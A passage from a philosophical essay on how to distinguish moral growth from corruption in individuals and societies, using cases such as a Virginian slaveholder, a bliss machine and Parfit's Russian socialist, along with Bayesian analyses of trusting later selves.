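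This seems too hasty in one respect. The dictator presumably believes in his religion because he thinks it is true, so he may want to be devout only if it is true. But Yudkowsky's procedure lets him disown desires, and he might disown any that could lead him away from his faith. Whether he changes his mind then depends on which of his wishes the procedure considers first. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* raises the same worry about sadists, who might understand everything and still enjoy cruelty.

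Focusing on fanatics may also make us overlook less obvious forms of capture. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociologist argues that ideologies are often most powerful when people mistake them for neutral common sense. She points out that the United States presented liberal democracy as a cause for all humanity while supporting anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66. A defender of the essay replies that fanatical anti-communism was to blame, and that liberal societies at least have courts, elections and a free press to expose such crimes. Another commenter finds this excuse too convenient, since communists also say their worst governments betrayed communism.

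The definition of capture doesn't depend on how extreme an ideology is. A polite society with free elections could still be captured if it dismissed certain objections so automatically that nobody considered them. It would be less captured than a police state because critics could keep raising those objections, but they might be ignored for centuries.

Outsiders have often had to end the worst cases of ideological capture. According to the essay, Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. If an ideology captured all of humanity during a long reflection, there would be no foreign armies or foreign critics. People would have to wait for its leaders to die or for a new generation to rebel, but longer lives could keep the leaders in power, and children could be designed not to rebel.

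## Tests for telling moral growth from corruption

People raised in an ideology and people who have just escaped one may both feel that they see the truth. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling moral growth from corruption. Three cases help show how well each test works.

- *The novel.* A woman gives much of her time and money to strangers. She learns that a certain novel regularly turns readers into egoists, who care only about themselves, and that it would do the same to her. The book contains no false claims and no logical errors.
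- *The bliss machine.* A man thinks friendship and achievement matter more than pleasure. People who use a machine that produces intense bliss usually come out believing that time in the machine is the highest good. It works by sending the brain very strong reward signals, of the same kind that people get from travel, good food or love.
- *The slaveholder.* A planter in Virginia in the 1820s believes that the people he enslaves are content. On a trip to Philadelphia, he hears several people who escaped from slavery describe whippings and the sale of their children. He decides that slavery is wrong and frees everyone he holds.

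A good test should count the slaveholder's change as growth. Most people would want it to reject the machine and probably the novel, although people who had tried either would disagree.

### Approval in advance

On one view, a change in someone's values is growth only if she would have approved of it beforehand, knowing what she would come to value and how. This test protects people from anyone who wants to remake them. If someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer, he refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The change therefore isn't growth, even if the murderer he would become would be pleased with the bargain.

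The altruist would refuse to read the novel, and the man who values friendship would refuse to enter the machine. But the planter would refuse too, so this test rules out the clearest case of growth. If someone had told him that he would come home from Philadelphia and give up most of his wealth, he would have been appalled and might have cancelled the trip.

We could instead ask whether the starting self approves of the *method*. The planter probably agrees that people should believe honest witnesses. But the altruist probably approves of reading honest novels, so the novel passes this test too. The planter might say that he only meant white witnesses. Courts in the slave states generally did not let Black people testify against white people, so many of his neighbours would have agreed with him. The result depends on how broadly we describe the method, and people can usually find a description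 that gives the answer they want.

Advance approval also requires knowledge that people may not be able to get. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, and if it also changes her core preferences and goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. In another, discussed in Paul (2019), someone has to decide whether to become a vampire. He can know everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what it is like to be one.

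The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several objections to the claim that people cannot know beforehand what some experiences will be like. Someone who helped raise a much younger sibling may know a good deal about being a parent. People differ in how well they can imagine unfamiliar experiences, so perhaps the problem is only a lack of imagination. Paul replies that if a person's past has taught her what parenthood is like, parenthood will not be transformative for her. The objections are less convincing in extreme cases, such as a person blind from birth deciding whether to have an operation that would let her see. If growth required a person to approve the change beforehand with full understanding, she could not grow by gaining sight.

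People often set out to acquire values they don't yet understand. A review of the book *Aspiration* gives the example of Gina, a college student who doesn't care much for classical music but has glimpsed something in it that she thinks she is missing, so she considers a music appreciation course. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people like Gina act on a special kind of reason. They know their grasp of a value is poor and want to improve it. Callard argues that learning to value something new can't just be a way of satisfying the values one already has. Gina can approve in advance of trying to appreciate the music, but not of the particular values she will end up with.

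Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's learners seem joyless, with an intellectual respect for what they pursue but no desire for it. Gina might enjoy some of the music and want more. If so, her growth begins with an ordinary desire, and advance approval may cover more cases than Callard thinks. But it still wouldn't cover the planter, who had no sense of what he was missing and no wish to improve.

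The starting self's values may also be the problem. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses *adaptive preferences*, which people form by ceasing to want what they can't have, like the fox who decides the grapes out of his reach are sour. A girl in a village with no school for girls may say she doesn't want to read, and may disapprove of becoming a woman who does. It would be perverse to treat her disapproval as a reason to leave her as she is. Elster suggests we can be more confident that a preference isn't adaptive if the person is free to choose otherwise. The same check applies to the later self, because someone who could never leave the bliss machine would have a strong motive to decide that he loved it.

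### Approval in hindsight

If the starting self knows too little to judge a change in her values, perhaps the later self should judge it. On this view, a change is growth if the person approves of it afterwards, knowing how it happened. By then she has had the experience she lacked at the start, and she may remember what it was like to hold her old values.

The planter passes the self-ratification test easily, since he is glad he went to Philadelphia. But the altruist will be just as glad she read the novel, and the machine's users will be gladder still. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that all of someone's friends and relatives have become vampires and all say it is the best thing that ever happened to them. Their enthusiasm doesn't show whether they have found something wonderful or simply acquired a vampire's tastes.

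It is also unclear why the later self's approval should outweigh the starting self's refusal. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* raises this problem for the decision to have a child, since a person's values when she decides may differ from her values as a parent.

Regret is much stronger evidence of corruption than approval is of growth. Suppose that 95% of people who grow are glad of it afterwards, and so are 90% of people who are corrupted. If we start with even odds that a change was growth, the person's approval raises the probability only to 51%, while her regret would lower it to 33%. These numbers are invented, but approval is weak evidence whenever most people approve of whatever they have become. Someone who regrets a change has judged it badly even though the change could have led her to approve of it.

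### Approval at each step

We could also divide a large change into small steps and ask the person to approve each one before she takes it. This seems to avoid the problems with both advance approval and hindsight, because she doesn't have to judge a distant future self she can't understand or a change that is already complete.

A variant of Gandhi's choice, nicknamed "murder-Gandhi", shows what can go wrong. Gandhi is offered $1 million for each weaker pill he takes, and each one lowers his reluctance to kill by one percentage point. A 99% Gandhi would still be a pacifist, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he takes a pill. Thinking ahead, he decides he can safely take five.

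But 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he minds violence a little less than the original did. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to five points less reluctant than he is, then 95% Gandhi will go down to 90%, 90% Gandhi to 85%, and so on. After 100 pills he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill anyone. He has become the murderer he first refused to become, even though he approved of every step.

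Approval of changes to one's values isn't transitive. One version of a person can approve of becoming a second, and the second of becoming a third, even though the first would never agree to become the third. Taking smaller steps doesn't help, because it only makes each step easier to accept.

We could give the original Gandhi a veto over every later step, so that he stops at 95%. But the planter may also have changed gradually. Perhaps the first witness convinced him that some masters are cruel, the third that the law should restrain them, and the tenth that nobody should own another person. If his original self had held a veto, he would have stopped at restraining cruel masters.

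Good changes are often gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who smile at each other, then have coffee, then have dinner. No single step transforms either of them, but decades later both have become people they could not have imagined. Similarly, according to Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, Callard thinks people become parents over a long period of imagining, learning and spending time with children.

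Gandhi takes each pill for the money, which has nothing to do with whether killing is acceptable, whereas the planter changes his mind at each step because of what he learns about slavery. So it may be more useful to look at what causes a change than at who approves of it.

### Whether the same method would have worked for anything

One such test is whether the method could have persuaded the person of anything. If a fiery speaker could have convinced his audience of the opposite just as easily, their change of mind is evidence of his skill more than of the truth of what he said.

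The planter's change passes. If the witnesses had described kind masters and said they wished they could go back, he would have kept his old opinion. The change caused by the machine probably fails, because a machine that gave the same bliss for counting bricks would presumably lead its users to value counting bricks. A user might reply that he values the bliss itself, and that he learned how good it was by feeling it. But then it's hard to see why he values bliss from the machine more than bliss from anywhere else.

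The novel passes the test, or at least does well. Its message turns readers into egoists, and a different message might leave them unmoved. This suggests that the test isn't strict enough, because an idea's content may appeal to a weakness in people's thinking. A conspiracy theory may spread because it flatters the people who believe it, and a duller theory from the same source might not spread.

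The test can also be too strict. A father would have loved whichever child he had, and most people become attached to whatever town they grew up in, but it would be odd to call these attachments corruption. Realists can say that insensitivity to content is usually suspicious because a method that could persuade people of anything is a poor guide to the truth, but idealising subjectivists need another explanation.

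### Where the value came from

A related test is whether the process that produced a value tends to produce correct values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with a factual belief. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

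In *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection is a pill of this kind. According to these arguments, it shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was morally right. Some of the arguments apply only to particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for instance, argue that an evolutionary explanation undermines the case for egoism but not for universal benevolence. If they are right, the novel moves its readers from a value with a respectable origin to one with a suspect origin.

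This kind of argument is hard to limit. The island's founders treasured the love between parents and children, which is what we would expect natural selection to produce. Dale and Saad worry that an AI that learns to reject prejudice against animals because it comes from human tribalism might reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. An argument that undermined *all* human values would not help, because it would count equally against the starting self and the later self.

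Subjectivists cannot ignore these arguments either. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong. Suppose she would drop this view after ideal reflection because of certain facts about how it evolved. Then, on a simple subjectivist theory, evidence for those facts is evidence that she is mistaken now.

The test works best when it compares old and new values. The planter's belief that slavery was acceptable made him rich, so he had a strong motive to hold it. His new belief that slavery was wrong cost him a fortune. The loss rules out financial gain, a common reason for holding false beliefs, as his motive for the new one. It doesn't prove the new belief is true, since people also give fortunes to cults.

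We can check the facts that a change in values relied on, even though we can't fully check a method's reliability without already knowing which moral views are correct. For example, people who have lived in slavery are much better witnesses to what it is like than those who profit from it, and we can recognize this without settling any moral question.

### A history free of manipulation

Philosophers who study autonomy ask what makes a value someone's *own*. In an influential 1971 answer, Harry Frankfurt looked at how a person's desires fit together. On his view, she acts of her own free will if she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. In his example, an unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes this desire would not move him to take it. Frankfurt did not think it mattered how someone came to have her desires, so his view would not distinguish the planter from a contented user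 of the machine.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele argues that how a person acquired her values matters to whether she is autonomous. In his example, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who developed her devotion to philosophy over many years. Beth is just as talented but prefers a more relaxed life, until her dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Both women now wholeheartedly approve of their values. But Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous with respect to them, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life.

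John Christman (1991) asks whether the person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it, provided that nothing impaired her ability to reflect. This test works well for Beth's case. It is less helpful with someone whose upbringing taught her never to object, because we would first have to decide whether that upbringing had impaired her reflection, and people who disagree about her values will probably disagree about that too.

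One way to make the idea more practical is to ask how far the person directed the process, and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Suppose three people come to love jazz:

- Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully until he begins to enjoy it.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.
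- Finley watches a few videos that an algorithm recommends, then many more, and is obsessed within weeks.

Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, although they end up loving the same music. Finley's is less clear. Nobody coerced him, but he didn't set out to change, and the company behind the algorithm profited from keeping him watching. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes like Elsa's nor prevent legitimate ones.

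This criterion can also reject changes that people would welcome. Some changes may be dangerous to stop halfway. The criterion would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could opt out. Its supporters may accept this drawback, because anyone with the power to do that could also impose a worse change.

Manipulation doesn't always lead to corruption, either. Suppose that the planter never went to Philadelphia, and that his daughter, knowing he would refuse to read a fugitive's memoir, hid one inside the covers of a farming manual. She manipulated him into reading it, but he seems to have grown as much as he would have on the trip. On the other hand, the altruist can choose to read the novel, take as long as she likes, and stop at any page. If she finishes it as an egoist, almost nothing is wrong with how she became one.

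### Asking people which changes are wise

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people to judge changes in values. They defined one value as *wiser* than another in a given situation if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. This might be because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. They distinguished this from a change of focus, in which someone just decides that something quite different is important.

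The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in answering, and turned each person's responses into a short description of a value.

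Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one of these values to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow runs from giving people a list of different viewpoints to helping them put their own understanding into words.

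The judgements were surprisingly consistent. Random answers would probably have produced many circular rankings, but Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small loop. They also showed participants where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair.

This is some evidence that people with different politics share an idea of what becoming wiser means and can apply it to people unlike themselves. It is much weaker evidence that the changes they approved were improvements. The participants read stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the whole process typically took 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to write equally good stories about the same changes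 in reverse and see whether people approved of those too, which would mean they were judging the storytelling rather than the changes.

Even perfect agreement would prove little, since free Virginians in the 1820s might have agreed that the planter had lost his mind.

The definition is useful, however, because it distinguishes the planter from the egoist. Suppose the planter had always believed that a decent man doesn't hurt people who have done him no harm. The witnesses showed him that he had been hurting such people every day, so his new view makes clear what his old value required. The novel's reader used to care about strangers and now doesn't, which looks like a change of focus. The machine's user has also given up friendship and achievement for something else.

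But a clever enough storyteller could describe almost any change as a clarification. The egoist might say that she had only ever helped strangers in order to feel good about herself, and that the novel led her to admit it. Some growth may also clarify nothing. If the planter had cared only about his own comfort, learning to care about other people would have been a complete break with his past, and a great improvement.

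### Using the tests together

The table shows how the three changes do on each test if the novel's reader and the machine's user act freely and the planter hears the witnesses in Philadelphia.

| Test | Novel | Bliss machine | Slaveholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the starting self approve of the result? | No | No | No |
| Does the later self approve? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could the person approve each step? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
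| Did the change depend on the content? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Did it come from a reliable source? | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, about the facts |
| Was the history free of manipulation? | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Does the new value clarify the old ones? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

The three kinds of approval give the same result in every case, so they can't distinguish growth from corruption here. The starting self's refusal is still a reason to find out what she fears losing. The planter stood to lose money and status, while the altruist would lose her concern for other people.

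The tests that look at what caused a change are more useful, although each has a counterexample and so can't *define* growth. Lies, pressure that prevents someone from leaving, and a method of persuasion that would have worked for any message all count against a change. Learning relevant facts counts in its favour, as does being able to explain in terms of one's old values why the new ones are better. These signs overlap, so passing several tests is weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were independent. For example, a person who lies to his followers can usually also persuade them of many different things.

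The case of the novel remains difficult because it does badly on only one question, whether the new value clarifies the old. The altruist could learn more by reading an equally good novel that defends altruism. If she ends up agreeing with whichever book she read last, neither has given her much reason to change. But if she stays an egoist after hearing the best replies, subjectivists will find it hard to say what went wrong. Realists could still say that egoism is false, but they would need an argument against egoism, not just a suspicion about the book.

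The islanders could use a similar check on the carer whose year in the common nursery turned her against special love for one child. They could send some people to live in the nurseries for a year and others to live in families. If each group came back favouring the arrangement it had lived in, they would have reason to think her conviction came mostly from getting used to the nursery. If both groups came back preferring nurseries, she might have noticed something the founders missed.

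## When to trust the judgement of a later self

Suppose the carer knew, before her year in the nursery, that she would come back believing that it is a vice to love one child more than the others. Should she adopt that view now and skip the year? Philosophers have studied this kind of question most closely for beliefs about facts, so this section begins there.

### Future beliefs

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed the *Reflection principle*, which is about predicting one's own opinions and has nothing to do with the long reflection. A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. According to the principle, if you learn that your future credence in a claim *A* will be *x*, your credence in *A* should be *x* now. With Cr₀ for present credences and Cr₁ for later ones:

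$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = x) = x$

If you don't know what you will think later, you should average over the possibilities. If an islander thinks a study is equally likely to leave her 90% or 30% confident that nurseries are healthier for children, she should be 60% confident today.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each seem fair to a person but together guarantee that she loses money. Suppose Ida thinks there is an even chance that by next year she will be 90% confident that nurseries are healthier. She also thinks that, even if this happens, there is only a 60% chance that they are. She agrees to sell a bookmaker a ticket for £60 that pays £100 if nurseries are healthier, but the sale only goes ahead if her confidence reaches 90%. If it does, she will think £90 a fair price to buy the ticket back, and she will lose £30. The bookmaker also offers her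 an even bet of £15, which she wins if her confidence reaches 90%. She loses £15 either way, because winning this bet only halves her £30 loss.

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) discusses several cases in which following the principle would be absurd. In one, from David Christensen (1991), a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it shouldn't become 99% confident beforehand. In another, from William Talbott (1991), a woman is eating spaghetti. She knows she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti for 10% of her dinners. While she is eating, she shouldn't lower her credence that the meal is spaghetti to 10%.

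Briggs therefore restricts the principle to people who are certain that their future evidence will be true and that they will respond to it correctly. Since hardly anyone can be certain of this, Briggs also gives a more general rule with a correction:

$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = x) = x - D_x$

Here $D_x$ is how far you expect a credence of *x* to exceed what your evidence will support. Suppose a magician called Persi is so eloquent that you will believe whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows the result, and that otherwise he will guess. If he says "heads", you will be certain, but there is only a 95% chance that he is right. The correction is 5 percentage points, so your credence in heads now, assuming you will later be certain of it, should be 95%. With the flying drug, the correction removes the effect entirely.

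According to Briggs, the Dutch book shows *self-doubt* rather than irrationality. Ida suspects that her beliefs won't fit together properly over time, which may be sensible if she is about to spend a year among enthusiasts. Van Fraassen (1995) later defended his approach without relying on Dutch books.

Briggs's rule follows from the laws of probability, but it doesn't determine how large the correction should be. In another example, an agnostic expects that studying at a certain university would make her 90% confident that God exists, because all the professors there think people may choose what to believe. She might see this as a threat to her judgement and ignore the prediction. She might instead think she would learn to notice a kind of evidence she currently misses, in which case she should be 90% confident already. Or she might expect the university to partly distort her judgement and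 partly improve it. The carer can view the nursery in the same three ways. If she is sure that the year would only show her true and relevant things, she should change her mind now.

### Being glad afterwards

A similar principle seems to hold for values. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) considers one called Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, someone should have a preference now if she reasonably expects to have it later, expects it to be reasonable, and expects to be in no worse a position to judge than she is now.

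Harman argues that you can reasonably be glad of a choice later even though you shouldn't have made it. Suppose a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. If she does, she will love the child and reasonably won't wish she had waited, though she might admit that her life would have gone better if she had. She should still wait. Her later preference would be reasonable because she would love a particular child, and when she is deciding, she has no such child to love.

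Harman thinks preferences differ from beliefs. If the truth about something doesn't change, a person's beliefs about it should match the same truth at fourteen and at thirty, but what it is reasonable for her to prefer can change because she comes to love different people.

The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would love whichever child she had later. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely cope. Mary would be intensely glad of a fifth child if she had one, and only mildly glad to have stopped at four, but she still shouldn't have a fifth.

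Expecting to be glad about a choice is sometimes a good reason to make it. If Harman stays in to work on a paper, she will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice. Future gladness is therefore some evidence for a choice, unless something else explains the gladness, such as misleading evidence, an attachment that the choice itself created, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

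The people of year 500 have attachments of this kind to the friends they grew up with in the nurseries, and most of them would never have been born if the founders' way of life had continued. They could be right to be glad that the family ended, even if the founders had no good reason to end it. So a founder who could question them should ask how often children are ill or lonely, not whether people are happy with how things turned out. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on what parents tell her. She discusses the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because it reflects their gladness that their own children exist.

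How far the founders should defer also depends on what moral claims are about. If moral realism is true, the islanders' verdict on the family is a belief about the same truth the founders were looking for, and Briggs's rule applies to it. If idealising subjectivism is true, the verdict may be true only relative to the islanders. Just as the girl can agree that she will be right to be glad of her child, the founders could then agree that their descendants will be right to reject the family and still have no reason to reject it themselves.

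### The Russian who bound himself

Derek Parfit (1984) describes a man who refuses to defer to his later self. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of her husband as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

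People can normally release others from promises made to them, unless something clouds their judgement. A smoker, for example, may beg for the cigarettes he asked a friend to keep from him. But Parfit supposes that the older husband is thinking clearly. His wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married and regards her husband as, in a sense, someone else.

This relies on Parfit's view that a person's identity over time consists mainly in links such as memory, intention and character, which can weaken. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the example is more complicated than he allows, and that living by his view might be harder than he thinks. One worry is that people could disown their past selves whenever it suited them. Parfit replies that others needn't believe a man who says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning.

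*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) contains an earlier version of the story, in which the young man says only "later self". The word "corrupted" adds an accusation that nothing in the story supports except the young man's present ideals. A young landowner who feared becoming soft-hearted could make his wife promise never to let him free his serfs, and could also call his later self "corrupted".

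The wife's loyalty to the young man also doesn't tell her whether the younger or the older husband is right about the land. She could ask why he changed his mind. If he has only grown used to comfort, his new opinion gives her no reason to think the young man was wrong. But if he has seen neighbouring peasants receive land and lose it to moneylenders within a year, the young man would have wanted to know this. He cared about the peasants, so keeping her promise to the letter might defeat its purpose.

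### Giving every self a say

A person could try to be fair to all their past, present and future selves instead of choosing between them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew sets out a way to do this in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. In an essay for Cardiff University, he argues that he should treat himself as a collective of these selves and take a weighted average of their different values.

Suppose a woman's present self rates life without children at 8 and life as a parent at 4. If she adopts a child, her later self will rate parenthood at 9, and if she doesn't, her later self will still rate life without children at 8. If both selves' ratings get equal weight, adopting scores 6.5 and not adopting scores 8. Adopting scores higher only if her later self gets more than 80% of the weight.

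The result depends on the weights, and no way of setting them is obviously neutral. On the island, counting every year equally would favour whoever changed people's values early and permanently. If the forged study of year 210 turned everyone against the family for good, opponents of the family would have 58% of the weight over the 500 years. Giving corrupted selves less weight would avoid this, but people would first need a test for corruption.

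Parfit argues that a person can rationally care less about a future self to whom she is less connected psychologically. His argument is about self-interest, but it suggests another way to weight a later self's judgement in moral disagreements. This would let the young Russian discount the cynical landowner, but also let the Virginian planter discount the man who came back from Philadelphia.

A weighted average of the earlier and later selves' preferences makes most sense when they simply want different things, as they may when deciding whether to adopt a child. It is less suitable when one self might have discovered something the other doesn't know. If the later planter has learned what slavery is like, his earlier self needs to hear the evidence, and a compromise between them would leave some people enslaved.

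When a government nudges people towards an experience that changes their values, their approval afterwards is as weak a test of the nudge as it was of the bliss machine. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this objection, and *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses it.

### A shocking verdict as evidence

The founders can learn something about the islanders' reflection from its conclusion. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that the reflection will be sound and a 30% chance that something will corrupt it. They expect sound reflection to end in the abolition of the family 10% of the time, and corrupted reflection 60% of the time. Out of 100 such islands, 7 would abolish the family after sound reflection and 18 after corrupted reflection. So if the founders hear that the family has gone, the chance that the reflection was sound falls to 7 in 25:

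$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.28$

If they hear that the family has survived, the chance rises to 84%. They can't consistently plan to distrust the islanders whichever report they hear, because the average of 28% and 84%, weighted by how likely each report seemed beforehand, has to equal their initial 70%.

The founders need to calculate the probability that the islanders' conclusion is true separately from the 28% chance that their reflection was sound. Suppose the founders began with a 10% credence that the family is a bad institution. They think a sound reflection that ends in abolishing it would be right 90% of the time, and that a corrupted one would give them no evidence either way. Their credence should now be 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.1, or about 32%. The news should make them trust the islanders less, but it should also more than triple their credence that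 the islanders are right. If the islanders are 95% confident, the correction in Briggs's rule is 63 percentage points. That is a large correction, but the founders still have a reason to investigate.

### The slaveholder's excuse

The obvious objection is that the planter could have reasoned the same way. He might have said that sound reflection would hardly ever lead people to condemn slavery, but that people misled by agitators often would condemn it. Using the founders' numbers, he would conclude that there was a 72% chance that corrupted thinking had led abolitionists to their view.

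His arithmetic would be correct, but he would need to defend his 10% estimate of how likely sound reflection is to condemn slavery. Sound reflection mostly reaches true conclusions, so that estimate is roughly his credence that slavery is wrong. He would be using his confidence that slavery is acceptable to discredit the evidence against it. If he had started by thinking that sound reflection had a 50% chance of condemning slavery, hearing the abolitionists' conclusion would have lowered his trust in their thinking only from 70% to 66%.

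The founders' 10% is open to the same challenge, so they need support for it that doesn't come from their own shock. They could ask how they came to value the family and whether they had a motive to believe in it. The planter, who profited from slavery, would probably have found its condemnation shocking whether or not it was true, while the people he enslaved would not have. He could also have asked whether he would be as suspicious of an equally surprising conclusion that made him richer.

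The estimates also depend on how broadly people define a shocking verdict. Over 500 years, even sound reflection will probably lead to something that would horrify the founders. If they expect this 90% of the time after sound reflection and 95% of the time after corrupted reflection, learning that it has happened should lower their confidence that the reflection was sound only from 70% to 69%. For a much larger drop, they would need a reason to connect corruption with the abolition of the family in particular, such as evidence that the people who ran the nurseries stood to gain from it.

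History can give some evidence of how often shocking moral conclusions come from bad reasoning, but people tend to count the conclusions they now accept as the sound ones. Counting factual mistakes is safer. For example, many educated reformers in the early twentieth century supported eugenics and relied on claims about heredity that turned out to be false.

The most useful check is to examine the process without looking at its conclusion. The founders could give the records to people who don't know what the islanders decided, and ask them whether witnesses spoke freely, whether the evidence was genuine, and whether critics got a hearing. The planter could have asked the same about the fugitives in Philadelphia. Suppose this had convinced him, before he considered the abolitionists' conclusion, that there was a 95% chance their reasoning was sound. Even with his own biased figures of 10%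 and 60%, he would still have had to accept a 76% chance that it was sound after considering their conclusion.

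## Moral progress and mere change in whole societies

Since the planter's trip to Philadelphia, every country in the world has outlawed slavery. Most people regard this as moral progress. But people judge their history by the values it left them with, so they might have seen progress whatever had happened.

### Why history seems to lead to the present

In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky (2008) has a character called Subhan argue that someone who judges past societies only by how much they differ from his own will see steady progress, even if values followed a random walk.

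Let $X_t$ be a society's position on some moral question in generation *t*, and suppose that each generation adds an independent random step with mean zero and variance σ². A historian in generation *T* looks back. The position in generation *t* differs from the historian's own by the *T* − *t* steps in between, and their variances add up:

$E[(X_T - X_t)^2] = \sigma^2 (T - t)$

The expected squared distance therefore shrinks by the same amount every generation and reaches zero in the historian's generation. If *T* is 100 and σ is 1, the typical distance is 10 in generation 0, about 7 in generation 50, and 1 in generation 99. Nothing pulls the society towards its final position. If it had ended up somewhere else, its historians would have seen an equally steady approach to that position.

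The illusion gets stronger as historians consider more questions. If the steps are normally distributed, the chance that the society was further from its final position in generation 0 than in generation 50 is only 65% for one question, but 99% for the combined distance on 26 independent questions.

Historians would see much the same growing resemblance to the present whether their society was really learning or merely changing, so the resemblance is no evidence of progress. It doesn't show that progress is an illusion either. Defining progress as, say, the spread of democracy doesn't help much because, as Yudkowsky points out, we would still have to explain how people who had no idea that democracy was good came to think so.

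In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes a common objection from his readers, who ask why, if moral change is random, we should care how future generations will judge us. He answers that he cares what he would think after doing things he expects to improve his views, and later generations may not have done those things. To use this answer, we need to know which processes improve people's views.

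### Convergence on liberal values

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that moral attitudes have moved in a liberal direction over history rather than at random. By "liberal" he means an outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He cites changes in attitudes on nine issues: war, murder, slavery, torture, execution, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation and colonialism. These changes fit a single coherent outlook, have continued in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society.

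If each issue had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine becoming more liberal would be 1 in 512. That calculation assumes that someone chose the issues and the direction beforehand, and that the issues moved independently. A historian who lists the issues on which his ancestors disagreed with him will always find that opinion has moved his way. The issues are also connected. American feminism, for example, grew partly out of the movement against slavery.

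Huemer, a moral realist, proposes a mechanism for moral progress. He argues that people have some ability to recognise moral truths, but emotion and culture distort their judgement. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and call for modest reforms. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism, since tolerating atheism would have departed too far from the norms of his day. Once people accepted his kind of toleration, later reformers could extend it. Huemer expects reformers to win more often than not, because they tend to reason better and to hold influential positions.

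One argument is that slavery ended because it was unjust. On this view, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so people were likely to recognise eventually that slavery was seriously unjust and abolish it. A sceptic will deny that moral beliefs have this tendency. Influential people can spread moral mistakes, as educated supporters of eugenics did.

Even if we rule out a random walk, some other force may have pushed values in one direction. For example, if ideas spread because they sound kind, a society's values could improve for centuries while most kind-sounding ideas are good, and then get worse when that changes.

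If Huemer is right, a long reflection would benefit from protecting dissenters and giving them time. But the islanders might also have abolished the family through twenty generations of modest reforms, each led by intelligent and influential people.

### Judging a change by how it happened

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) tries to avoid assuming which norms are better by evaluating how norms change. If a society changes its norms because it has learned something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She describes two ways to learn: correcting biases, and *experiments in living*, in which people try out a norm and see how it works.

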